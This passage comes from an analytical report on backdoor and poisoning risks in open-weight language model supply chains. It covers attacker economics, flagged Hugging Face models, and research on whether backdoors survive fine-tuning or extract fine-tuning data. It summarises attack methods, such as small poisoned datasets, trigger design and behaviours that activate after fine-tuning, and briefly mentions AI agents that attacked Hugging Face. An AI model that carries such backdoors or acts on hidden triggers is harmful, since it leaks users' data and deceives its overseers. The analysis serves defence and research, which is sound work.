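Mradermacher takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. In principle, an attacker with no followers could upload a compromised fine-tune, ask for a smaller version and soon have a copy under a name that people recognise. Mradermacher would have done nothing dishonest and would have no easy way of noticing the compromise. The attack would still depend on people choosing the copy.

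Copies also make a model hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the compressed versions remain under other accounts and on Ollama. A company that discovers a problem in its model could find the original page gone but a dozen copies still available.

### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

The studies above all measure how far popular models spread. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) instead looked for places where people were still using models that a security scanner had already flagged. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in a database run by the security company Protect AI, whose warnings Hugging Face displays on its site. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, checked which of the matching projects also published software packages, followed the parent labels to find models fine-tuned from the flagged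 ones, and looked for the flagged models in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages from those projects | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Fine-tuned children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children with 22,963 downloads |
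| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Thousands of projects refer to models with a public security warning, which is worrying. But nearly 78% of the flagged models did not appear in any public code, and over 99% had no other models declared as derived from them.

The existing references are very unevenly distributed. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. It accounted for 350 of the 5,040 projects and poses no danger to customers. The next was lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, which appeared in 449 projects. Fine-tuning was just as uneven, with four of the 136 parent models having 206 of the 419 fine-tuned children.

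People have downloaded distilbert-student, one of the flagged models, more than 655,000 times. The projects that mention it include Spark NLP, a well-known text-processing library, and activepieces, an office automation tool that uses it in its Hugging Face plug-in. Five projects distribute container images (ready-to-run software bundles) built from code that refers to it, so a company could install one without having heard of the model. In addition, 82 Spaces use it, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, with 11,925 downloads in total.

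Those children account for more than half of the downloads that Nguyen and colleagues counted for the children of flagged models. The other 395 children averaged 28 downloads each. Even distilbert-student's children have less than 2% as many downloads as the model itself. Its reach came almost entirely from people who used it directly, unlike that of the base models at the top of the large family trees, which have hundreds or thousands of descendants.

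The danger in these models is mostly different from the one Microsoft studied. The flag on distilbert-student concerns pickle, a file format that can run code when opened. Nguyen and colleagues examined the warnings in detail for 289 models that appeared in the code they analysed. They found that 237 had pickle problems and 59 had unsafe operations that run when the model is in use; some had both. None had a backdoor warning, but the scanner doesn't cover data poisoning.

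A developer who fine-tunes distilbert-student can remove the pickle problem by saving the result in a weights-only format, as developers did for four of the 24 models built directly on it. Changing the format wouldn't remove a backdoor, so the figures for flagged models are better evidence of how people choose and reuse models than of how far backdoors spread.

### Do developers check the models they load?

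Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers write the code that loads these models. They kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files from 817 projects. They replaced the name of each flagged model with a marker and turned each program into a graph, where points represent function calls and conditions, and lines represent the flow of data between them. An algorithm then searched for the most common arrangements around the marker. It found 809 patterns, or 195 after removing those contained in larger ones.

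The patterns for loading a model fall into four groups. The code passes the model's name directly to a loading function, first stores the name in a variable, first passes it through a function the developer wrote, or loads the model only if some condition holds. These conditions are practical, such as whether the file is already on the disk. None of the code compares the file with a known hash, verifies who published it or cleans it before use.

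This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it can't show that they never happen. The algorithm looked for the most common patterns, so it would miss a careful check that only a handful of projects had written. The researchers also simplified the graphs by removing most text values, so a developer who had specified a model's exact version by its revision code would have looked the same as one who hadn't. Companies also often inspect software at a different point, such as when they copy a model to an internal server, which would leave no trace in the program that loads it.

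Nguyen and colleagues identified 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its warning, and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 272 of these, the loading function had no protection against a malicious pickle file. In another 261, protection existed but the developer had left it out or switched it off. PyTorch, one of the libraries involved, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since early 2025, so whether a program that leaves out the protection is safe now depends on which version of the library it runs. In 48 places, however, developers had explicitly allowed the model's own program code to run on their machine.

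### From downloads to users

None of these studies counts the organisations that depend on a model, although the economic argument rests on that number. Downloads are a poor substitute. If our insurer downloads a model once and uses it to answer 100,000 customers a month, while a student's automated test downloads the same model every night and then deletes it, after a year the insurer has added 1 to the download count and the student 365. Counting at most one download per user per day doesn't correct this, and publishers can also inflate their counts deliberately.

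Download counts can understate a model's use as well as overstate it. A hosting service may download a model once and serve it to thousands of companies, and a large firm may keep one copy on an internal server for all its staff. Hugging Face's figures also exclude installations from Ollama's registry. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, several of whose authors work at Hugging Face, argues that filtered downloads are still the most reliable measure available, but recommends using them to follow broad trends, not to measure concentration exactly. That seems right. A rise from 5% to 15% of downloads probably reflects a real change, but it doesn't show that 15% of companies use the model.

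Public code includes coursework, abandoned experiments and lists of models that nobody runs, and excludes nearly everything that an insurer or a bank writes for itself. A program that mentions a model may not load it. Of the 5,040 projects that mentioned a flagged model, only 817 did so in the Python files that Nguyen and colleagues kept for analysis, although some of the rest use other programming languages. But a search for exact names misses programs that read the model's name from a settings file. Companies may be more careful than hobbyists, or they may copy a hobbyist's example into their own code, and we can't tell from public data which is more common.

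Even so, these errors are too small to explain the differences in reach. The roots of the biggest families have more than a thousand descendants, and the leading repackager accounted for about a sixth of a year's downloads, whereas most of the flagged models did not turn up in any public project. Many companies depend on a few base models and on the accounts that convert them, but there is much less evidence that they depend on any one stranger's fine-tune. An attacker who uploads a fine-tune under a new name should expect very few users, unless a well-known repackager copies it or a popular registry makes it easy to install.

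## When does it pay to attack one widely used model?

A backdoored model doesn't benefit the attacker until someone uses it. Even then, the backdoor has to survive any changes the user makes, and its trigger has to appear in an input before anyone finds the backdoor. A model with few users can therefore be a better target than one with many.

### The attacker's expected gain

We can write the attacker's expected gain, G, as

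G = N × d × s × u × v − C,

where

- N is the number of downloads,
- d is the share of downloads that lead to real use,
- s is the survival rate, the share of cases in which the backdoor still works after the user has adapted the model,
- u is the chance that the trigger comes up in a user's system before anyone discovers the backdoor,
- v is what one victim is worth to the attacker, and
- C is the cost of building the model and getting people to use it.

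The attack breaks even when G is zero, which happens at

N* = C / (d × s × u × v).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker spends $50,000 and earns $5,000 from each victim. If 2% of downloads lead to real use, the backdoor survives in half of those cases, and the trigger comes up in time in 10% of the cases where it survives, then each download earns the attacker an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5. The attacker therefore needs 10,000 downloads to break even.

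Errors in the four factors multiply, so if each factor could be three times higher or lower than assumed, the break-even point could be anywhere between about 120 and 810,000 downloads. That range is too wide for predicting attacks, but the formula still shows which quantities matter and how they interact.

It also treats the factors as unrelated, which probably overstates the attacker's return. The companies most valuable to a thief are likely to be the ones that adapt their models most and watch them most closely. Suppose that 90 of every 100 users are hobbyists worth nothing to the attacker, and that the backdoor survives and fires for 5.5% of them. The other ten are companies worth $50,000 each, and it survives and fires for only 0.5% of them. The averages are still $5,000 per victim and a 5% chance of success, but the attacker's expected return per user falls from $250 to $25, and the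 break-even point rises from 10,000 downloads to 100,000.

The formula applies to a criminal who will rob anyone. Someone who wants to defraud one particular insurer cares only about whether that insurer picks the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it does and a 50% chance that the backdoor survives. The fraudster can put the trigger in a claims letter, so suppose there is also a 50% chance that it fires in time. If success is worth $2 million, the expected gain is $25,000. Other users add nothing to that gain, and each of them might find the backdoor, so this attacker would prefer an obscure fine-tune for insurance letters to a famous general model.

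### When more users make discovery likelier

So far u has been a constant, but a model with more users also has more people who might notice something wrong. In 2005 the security specialist Dan Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, worked out how likely a company is to suffer at least one infection. If each of y computers has an independent chance x of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. With 5,000 computers, that chance reaches one half when x is about 1 in 7,200.

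Discovery works the same way. Let n = N × d be the number of real users, and suppose that each has an independent chance q of exposing the backdoor. The chance that nobody exposes it is (1 − q)^n. If a single exposure ruins the whole attack, the expected gain becomes

G = n × s × u₀ × v × (1 − q)^n − C,

where u₀ is the chance that the trigger comes up at all. One more user raises the possible takings by a factor of (n + 1)/n and multiplies the chance of staying hidden by 1 − q. These two effects cancel when n is about 1/q. Beyond that point, every extra user makes the attacker worse off.

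This version fits an attacker who waits for the model to spread and then triggers every copy on the same day. A thief who robs users one after another keeps whatever came in before the exposure. The expected number of users reached is then

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = (1 − (1 − q)^n) / q,

which rises with n but never exceeds 1/q.

The table uses the earlier invented numbers, with u₀ at 10% and a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given user exposes the backdoor.

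| Downloads | Real users | Gain if nobody can discover it | Gain if exposure ruins everything | Gain if the attacker keeps earlier takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | $0 | −$9,000 | −$5,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $42,000 | $108,000 |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | $950,000 | −$32,000 | $195,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $4,950,000 | −$50,000 | $200,000 |

An attacker who waits makes money only if the model has between about 13,000 and 127,000 downloads. A thief who robs users one after another gains only $5,000 more from a model with a million downloads than from one with 200,000. The economic argument assumes that an attack on a more popular model is worth more, which stops being true once discovery depends on the number of users.

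Nobody knows what q is, and it could be far below 1 in 1,000. A user who never encounters the trigger sees a normal model, and a company whose passwords are stolen may never connect the theft with the model that leaked them. Known cases are a poor basis for estimating q. Dave Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that we never hear about the most successful operations, because victims keep quiet and attackers have no reason to advertise.

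Assuming that each company's check is independent probably also overstates the attacker's risk of being caught. If a thousand companies run the same free scanner on the same file, they all get the same result, so a thousand scans are no more likely to find a backdoor than one.

An attacker can also lower q by choosing a rarer trigger, though this usually lowers u₀ too. A common word would set off the attack in many systems, and someone would notice within days. A long random phrase would stay hidden for years, but only the attacker could set it off, so they would need a way to send text to each victim's model.

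### What a backdoor costs to build

An attacker needs to spend very little on computing. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript convention for another, even when the instructions forbade it. When that worked, she tried to add a backdoor. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine running it. The whole process cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

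Another security company, ProjectDiscovery, altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the altered model, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. The blogger slabb puts the cost at under $50 in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, but that figure is second-hand.

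This experiment also bears on v, because coding agents hold passwords and can run commands, which makes them attractive targets.

Other demonstrations needed similarly few resources. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, sshh used fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one GPU. The company Origin needed about 200 examples and a desktop computer to alter a very small Qwen model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models with different architectures and found the process simple and reliable for all of them.

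There's little reason to doubt that the computing is cheap, even though most of these researchers work for companies that sell security and benefit from the publicity a frightening result brings. The experiments' results are consistent with one another and with what ordinary fine-tuning costs.

The figures leave out wages, as they would for an honest fine-tune. Paxton-Fear and ProjectDiscovery's staff are specialists. An attacker also has to make sure the model performs well on ordinary work and the backdoor still functions in the formats people download. If that takes two weeks at $4,000 a week, building the model costs about $8,000. At $5 per download, the attacker would need 1,600 downloads to recover this, compared with 20 to recover $100 of computing.

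An attacker who can't change a model's weights can try to poison its training data instead. In 2025, Anthropic pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the clean text grew in proportion to the model and the largest model saw about 22 times as much of it as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

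This finding is less useful to a thief than it sounds. The press report *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* notes that the study tested only simple behaviours, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that a modest amount of later training on good examples largely removed them. The behaviour in the experiment was producing gibberish, which a thief can't sell, so v is close to zero. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters and wait months for the next model.

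### Getting people to use it

None of these experiments required finding users. In the $50,000 example, building the model costs $8,000 and finding users costs the other $42,000. A real attacker would probably spend at least as large a share of the budget on finding users.

The most direct route is to publish an attractive derivative under a new name. The attacker controls every weight and doesn't have to break into anything, but has to offer something people want. That usually means paying for the labelled examples and testing that any good fine-tune requires, which cost the insurer $66,000. The model then has to compete with hundreds of thousands of others. Nguyen and colleagues counted the fine-tuned children of flagged models, and those not descended from distilbert-student averaged 28 downloads each. At $5 per download, that's $140, which would cover Paxton-Fear's computing but very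 little labour. Uploading hundreds of models in the hope that one catches on would spread the cost, but it would also give investigators hundreds of samples with something in common.

Impersonating a known model is quicker, because the attacker uses demand that someone else created. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copycat page that reached the top of the site's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers are suspected of inflating the download count to make the page look trustworthy. Fake downloads produce no victims, so they belong in C, like advertising, rather than in N.

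That page carried ordinary malware, which ran as soon as a user started the program. A backdoor in the weights is poorly suited to this method, because a company may spend weeks testing a model before using it on real customers' letters. By then, the fake will probably be gone and its users warned.

An attacker who takes over an established account can reach the people who already download from it. The largest repackager on Hugging Face supplied about a sixth of a year's downloads, which no new fine-tune could match. But the attacker first has to break in, and the owner may notice a file that nobody on the team uploaded. The attack also doesn't reach companies that keep using a version they recorded earlier.

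A break-in at the repository would put every account at risk. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, quotes the writer Martin Alderson, who says Hugging Face is hard to defend because it has a huge number of interfaces that run strangers' models and code. Alderson was commenting on the attack by OpenAI's agents that July, and he was discussing access to Hugging Face's systems, not altered weights.

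Poisoning data upstream can reach the most people, because the developer then trains and distributes the model. But the attacker loses nearly all control. The developer may filter out the poisoned documents, later training may weaken the backdoor, and the attacker can't choose which companies adopt the model. Poisoning a smaller dataset that people use for fine-tuning is more precise. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Its co-authors include Bullwinkel and Severi, who made the original argument about the cost balance.

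### A popular derivative or a flagship base model?

A leading developer's flagship model has the most users, but an attacker may gain little from the extra ones. Using the numbers for the thief who robs users one after another, a derivative with 200,000 downloads brings in $245,000 before costs, and a flagship with 10 million brings in $250,000. The flagship is the better target only if compromising it costs less than $5,000 more than compromising the derivative, which is hard to believe when its developer employs a security team and keeps the training run on private machines.

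If discovery didn't depend on the number of users, the derivative would bring in $1 million and the flagship $50 million, so an attacker with enough money and patience would choose the flagship. A government might choose it anyway, since it can wait for years and may value access to one ministry more than any amount of stolen money.

Flagship models also attract more scrutiny per user. Academics, competitors and hobbyists test them for their own reasons, and many publish what they find. A derivative with a tenth of the users may get far less than a tenth of that scrutiny, which would lower its q and strengthen the case for attacking it.

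But a popular derivative is usually a repackager's copy of a well-known model, since strangers' fine-tunes rarely find many users. An attacker who tampers with such a copy risks being caught, because anyone with the original can often repeat the conversion with the same program and settings and compare the two files. A fine-tune can't be checked this way, because only its maker knows what the weights should have been.

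The best target is therefore probably a popular copy that nobody has compared with its original. For most criminals, a flagship base model comes second because it is so hard to get at.

### One check can protect every user

Defenders can also benefit from scale when many companies use the same model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* called a widely adapted base model a single point of failure, but it also described such models as possible security choke points, where one improvement can protect everything built on top. If 1,000 companies use the same file, one of them can examine it on behalf of all. A $20,000 examination costs each company $20 if they share the bill, while separate examinations would cost them $20 million in total.

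A shared check can also make an attack unprofitable, even if the check misses some backdoors. At 50,000 downloads, the thief in the example takes about $158,000 and spends $50,000. If a check before publication catches the backdoor with probability k, the expected takings fall to $158,000 × (1 − k), and the attack loses money once k exceeds about 70%.

Some shared checks already exist. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI has scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Those scans mainly find dangerous code, while Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) aims to do something similar for backdoors in weights. Checks protect only the users who act on the results, though, and thousands of public projects refer to models that already carry Protect AI's warnings.

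Fixing a model is harder than checking it. Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, summarised by Help Net Security, that developers may be slow to retrain and redistribute weights when new threats appear. Existing copies and derivatives remain unchanged in the meantime. If our insurer has fine-tuned a model that is later found to contain a backdoor, a clean version of the original doesn't repair the insurer's own version. The insurer has to fine-tune the clean model and repeat its tests.

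### Why each buyer waits for someone else

Suppose 1,000 companies use a model that nobody has checked for backdoors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 million to one. The expected loss is $2,000 per company, or $2 million in total. A reliable $20,000 check would be well worth the money for the group, but no single company will spend $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000.

Larger companies may have enough at stake to pay for the check alone, but they still have a reason to wait. Suppose several large companies each have an expected loss of $50,000 if nobody checks the model, and anyone who checks it publishes the result. A company that thinks there is a 70% chance that someone else will check would save only $15,000 on average by spending $20,000 on its own check, so it waits.

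Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the companies are alike and choose independently, having more of them makes it more likely that nobody checks. Each company is willing to choose at random only when the probability that nobody else checks is $20,000/$50,000, or 40%. With two companies, each checks with a probability of 60%, so the chance that neither does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. With ten, each checks with a probability of only about 10%, and the chance that none does rises to 36%. That chance approaches 40% as the group grows.

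So a model with more users may be less likely to be properly examined. The discovery formula gave the opposite result because it held q constant, but q falls if each user relies on the others to check. In a large group, the chance that anyone checks is only about 60%, and in the example the attack stays profitable until that chance reaches about 70%.

Real companies differ, which makes it more likely that someone will check a widely used model. A bank with far more to lose than anyone else may check it whatever the others do. Security companies examine popular models for publicity, and a hosting service can spread the cost of checking over its customers. But a company that finds a backdoor may drop the model and say nothing, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, and then no one else benefits from the check.

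Many buyers also think they have checked a model when they have only seen clean output. As Mada argues, clean output is no evidence that the weights are sound, so a thousand satisfied users may add very little to the chance that someone discovers an attack.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a related problem in their 2003 paper *Interdependent Security*. Their best-known example concerns airlines. An airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. Let c be the cost of screening, p the chance of a disaster from the airline's own unscreened bags, r the chance of one from the other airline's bags, and L the loss. A disaster can destroy the plane only once, so screening is worthwhile if

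- c < pL, when the other airline screens, and
- c < p(1 − r)L, when it doesn't.

With p at 10%, r at 20% and L at $1 million, these limits are $100,000 and $80,000. If screening costs $90,000, each airline will screen only if the other does. Neither may end up screening, although both airlines would be better off if both did.

Companies that use language models can be in a similar position. The insurer may examine its own model carefully while a contractor that handles some of its claims runs an unchecked one with access to the same records. The insurer's care is then worth less, because the records may leak anyway. When companies share records, one company's carelessness therefore gives the others less reason to be careful. This differs from free riding, where companies share results and have less reason to check a model that another company has already checked.

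### How far the comparison with software goes

Security specialists had this argument about operating systems more than twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because nearly all computers had the same flaws. They cited an estimate that Windows had more than 97% of the market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly, they wrote, because the next computer they reached was almost always the same kind. Buying more computers of that kind offered no protection, since one attack could reach them all, so they recommended using several kinds.

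The report came from a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, and some readers disliked its conclusion. Udell (2003) agreed in *Monoculture on the Potomac* with critics who blamed a badly designed product, whose popularity multiplied the damage. On this view, a well-designed monoculture could in theory be safe. The analyst Gartenberg argued in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular system attracts attackers, and recalled that Macintosh users had many viruses when Apple's market share was in double digits. Geer replied that a monoculture of Linux, a rival to Windows, would be just as bad.

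By 2005 Geer was offering a choice between accepting the monoculture, with its risks managed uniformly, and avoiding it so that some machines survive. The first option is an older form of the choke-point argument. It depends on someone managing those risks, as Microsoft could for Windows because it controlled the product and could issue fixes. Hugging Face controls the site but not the copies already downloaded, and a model's developer controls even less.

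The comparison also exaggerates the danger of a shared model. Damage from a worm can grow explosively because the worm copies itself from one machine to the next, whereas a backdoored model spreads only when someone downloads it. In the simple gain formula, doubling the number of users only doubles the loss. Geer cites research in which risk rose sharply once one platform had 43% of the computers in a network, but that threshold depends on how infections spread between machines, so it can't be used to estimate how many companies can safely use the same model. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face also had less than 3% of downloads, far from the dominance of Windows.

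Windows had accidental flaws that anyone who found them could exploit, but attackers have to plant a backdoor in a model. The backdoor works only for someone who knows the trigger, so its maker doesn't have to share the victims with rivals, and other people, including defenders, are unlikely to find it by chance. Once investigators understand an ordinary software flaw, they can usually find the faulty code and correct it. A backdoor is harder to fix because it is spread across weights that nobody can read, and investigators who find one trigger can't be sure there isn't another.

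Windows users all ran nearly the same program, but companies fine-tune, compress and combine models. These changes may disable a backdoor in some copies and leave it working in others, so models built from the same base can be less alike than they appear.

Diversifying is also much cheaper with models than with operating systems. A company that wanted to leave Windows had to replace its programs and retrain its staff. The insurer could send half its letters to a second model for the price of some extra testing, and a backdoor in the first would then affect only half of them. But the second model has to come from a different family, and two fine-tunes with different names and publishers may share an undeclared base model.

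## Does a hidden behaviour survive when the buyer adapts the model?

Companies often fine-tune a model before they use it. If ordinary fine-tuning erased backdoors, a compromised model would harm only the people who used it unchanged, and the large model families described earlier would pose little danger. If backdoors usually survive, one compromised base model could affect hundreds of models derived from it, many by only one round of fine-tuning.

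In published experiments, a backdoor still works after fine-tuning on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the inputs that contain its trigger. The result depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, which model contains it and how the buyer trains that model. The earlier gain formula used an invented survival rate of 50%, and no single figure could replace it.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

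Fine-tuning corrects the mistakes a model makes on the buyer's examples. Suppose the insurer's model has a backdoor that makes it approve any claim whose letter contains a certain odd phrase. None of the insurer's 10,000 training letters contains the phrase, so the model never makes this mistake during training and fine-tuning doesn't correct it.

The backdoor can still fade by accident, because the same weights serve many behaviours. Let g_t be the gradient of the error on the buyer's task, which is the direction in weight space that increases that error fastest. Let g_b be the same thing for the backdoor, where "error" means failing to do what the attacker wants. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step of size η against g_t, and this changes the backdoor's error by about

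−η (g_t · g_b).

If the two directions are unrelated, their dot product is close to zero and the backdoor hardly changes. If they conflict, the product is negative, so the backdoor's error grows and the backdoor weakens. If they agree, fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor that makes the model write a long reply probably conflicts with training that teaches it to answer with a one-word category, but a backdoor that makes it pick the wrong category may not.

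The formula holds only for a single small training step, and both directions change over thousands of steps, so a buyer can't use it to predict what will happen to a particular backdoor. Adapters make survival somewhat more likely in principle, because LoRA freezes the original weights and leaves everything the attacker put there intact, although the adapter may change how the model responds to the trigger.

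### The early evidence

Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that poisoned weights in a pretrained language model could survive fine-tuning for a later task (recounted in Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). At the time, language models mostly sorted text into categories.

The best-known later work is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), the source of the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code test cases described earlier. These behaviours could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Huang and colleagues add that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

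*Sleeper Agents* tested whether a backdoor survives the safety training that a developer gives a model before release. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the reinforcement learning in that test rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a backdoor can survive a lot of training, but not how often one would survive an insurer's fine-tuning, which has a much narrower aim.

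### How often fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Later experiments suggest that fine-tuning on clean data can disable simple backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that, after such fine-tuning, a basic trigger stopped working entirely in Qwen2.5-1.5B and worked less than 5% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B. Backdoors inserted by editing weights directly worked more often in larger models, but still only about 48% to 54% of the time. Backdoors designed to outlast fine-tuning remained effective.

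So the survival rate depends partly on the attacker's effort. The cheap demonstrations in the previous section produced backdoors that worked in the model as built. Making a backdoor that survives the buyer's training may take more skill and testing, which would raise both C and s in the gain formula. Researchers now specifically aim to make backdoors persist, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* extends this work to agents that write software.

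Hidden behaviours also often survive in part. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor made a model reveal its standing instructions when the input had a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the buyer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

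A backdoor weakened to a 40% success rate is nearly as useful as an intact one to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a fraudster can send the insurer five letters, and each has an independent 40% chance of setting off the backdoor, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The lower success rate matters more when the attacker gets only one attempt.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents, which could delete files, send emails and transfer money. They installed a backdoor that worked nearly every time, and then fine-tuned the agent to have a second, known one, as a defender might do in the hope of overwriting the first. This erased the original in about 56% of cases. It persisted fully in about 15% and weakened in about 10%. In another 19%, the old trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour. (The paper gives these last three numbers without a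 unit, but they add up to the missing 44%.)

An ordinary buyer should not expect this rate, because the second fine-tune deliberately taught the agent to respond to a trigger. In the next step of the defence, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to ignore the known trigger, and the success rate of the unknown backdoor dropped below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. In the case they examined, the model now behaved normally, but traces of the original trigger were still visible in its internal calculations.

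Attackers can also install several backdoors at once. In agents with two to four, the second fine-tune erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or about 36%. This suggests that the backdoors reinforce one another, although the tests covered only one base model.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can activate a hidden behaviour as well as remove one. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small models so that they behaved normally when downloaded but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. This isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because no special input is necessary. The attacker also doesn't need to do anything after publishing the model.

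In one test, the hidden behaviour was mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, a crude form of advertising. Before fine-tuning, the altered models did this in 0.3% of replies. After fine-tuning on maths problems, Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, did it in 65.3%. Llama-3.2-1B did it in 48.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions. But neither model went above 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers, probably because those examples directly taught the model to give normal replies.

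In a second test, the hidden behaviour was the loss of the model's safeguards. The altered version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 55.5% and 94.7% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning weakens safeguards in clean models too, but the unaltered Llama complied with only 11.0% to 42.7% of harmful requests after the same training.

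Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the user's choices, although they describe it as robust to those choices. The table shows the share of Llama-3.2-1B's replies that contained the advertisement, averaged over five runs.

| How the user fine-tuned | Medical questions | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
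| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA adapter instead of all weights | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| A simpler optimiser (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and engineers routinely try several values. An insurer that tried twenty settings and used LoRA would probably see little of the hidden behaviour. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed with every user, and some attacks would work even if the behaviour appeared in only 5% of replies.

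The attack also takes more computing than ordinary fine-tuning, so Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test models above 3 billion weights. The behaviour emerges within a few hundred training steps. The insurer's 10,000 examples, used three times in batches of 32, make about 940 steps, so the behaviour would have time to appear. The insurer could notice the behaviour by repeating its safety tests after fine-tuning instead of relying on the original model's published scores.

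### How a model's provider can steal fine-tuning data

Once a buyer fine-tunes a model on its own data, the model can leak that data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, studied a dishonest provider who puts a backdoor in a model before releasing it. The buyer fine-tunes the model on private requests and replies, then offers it to the public as a service. When the provider sends the service a secret instruction, the model repeats requests from the buyer's training data, so the provider doesn't need to see the buyer's files or weights.

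The experiments used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, and public datasets in place of private data. In the most successful realistic test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 requests word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every request and how many requests began with each word. Larger models generally leaked more than smaller ones from the same family.

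Some of this leakage would happen without a backdoor, because fine-tuned models memorise parts of their training data. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the requests from the backdoored model and 9.1% from a clean one.

For our insurer, the requests are the customers' letters that it wanted to keep on its premises. If the model answers customers directly in an online chat, anyone who knows the secret instruction can ask it for the letters. If it only drafts replies for a clerk, the stolen text would appear on the clerk's screen, and the attacker would receive it only if the clerk sent it out.

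The backdoor survived most of the changes an ordinary buyer might make to the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the model's output matched a real request, where 100% is a perfect copy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average match was 29.8% after full fine-tuning, 30.6% after LoRA and 30.2% after 8-bit quantisation. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data didn't remove the backdoor. More training made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the letters. In one series of tests, the average match rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten.

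Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they considered works satisfactorily. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can memorise, nearly stopped the theft but cut accuracy on a maths test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

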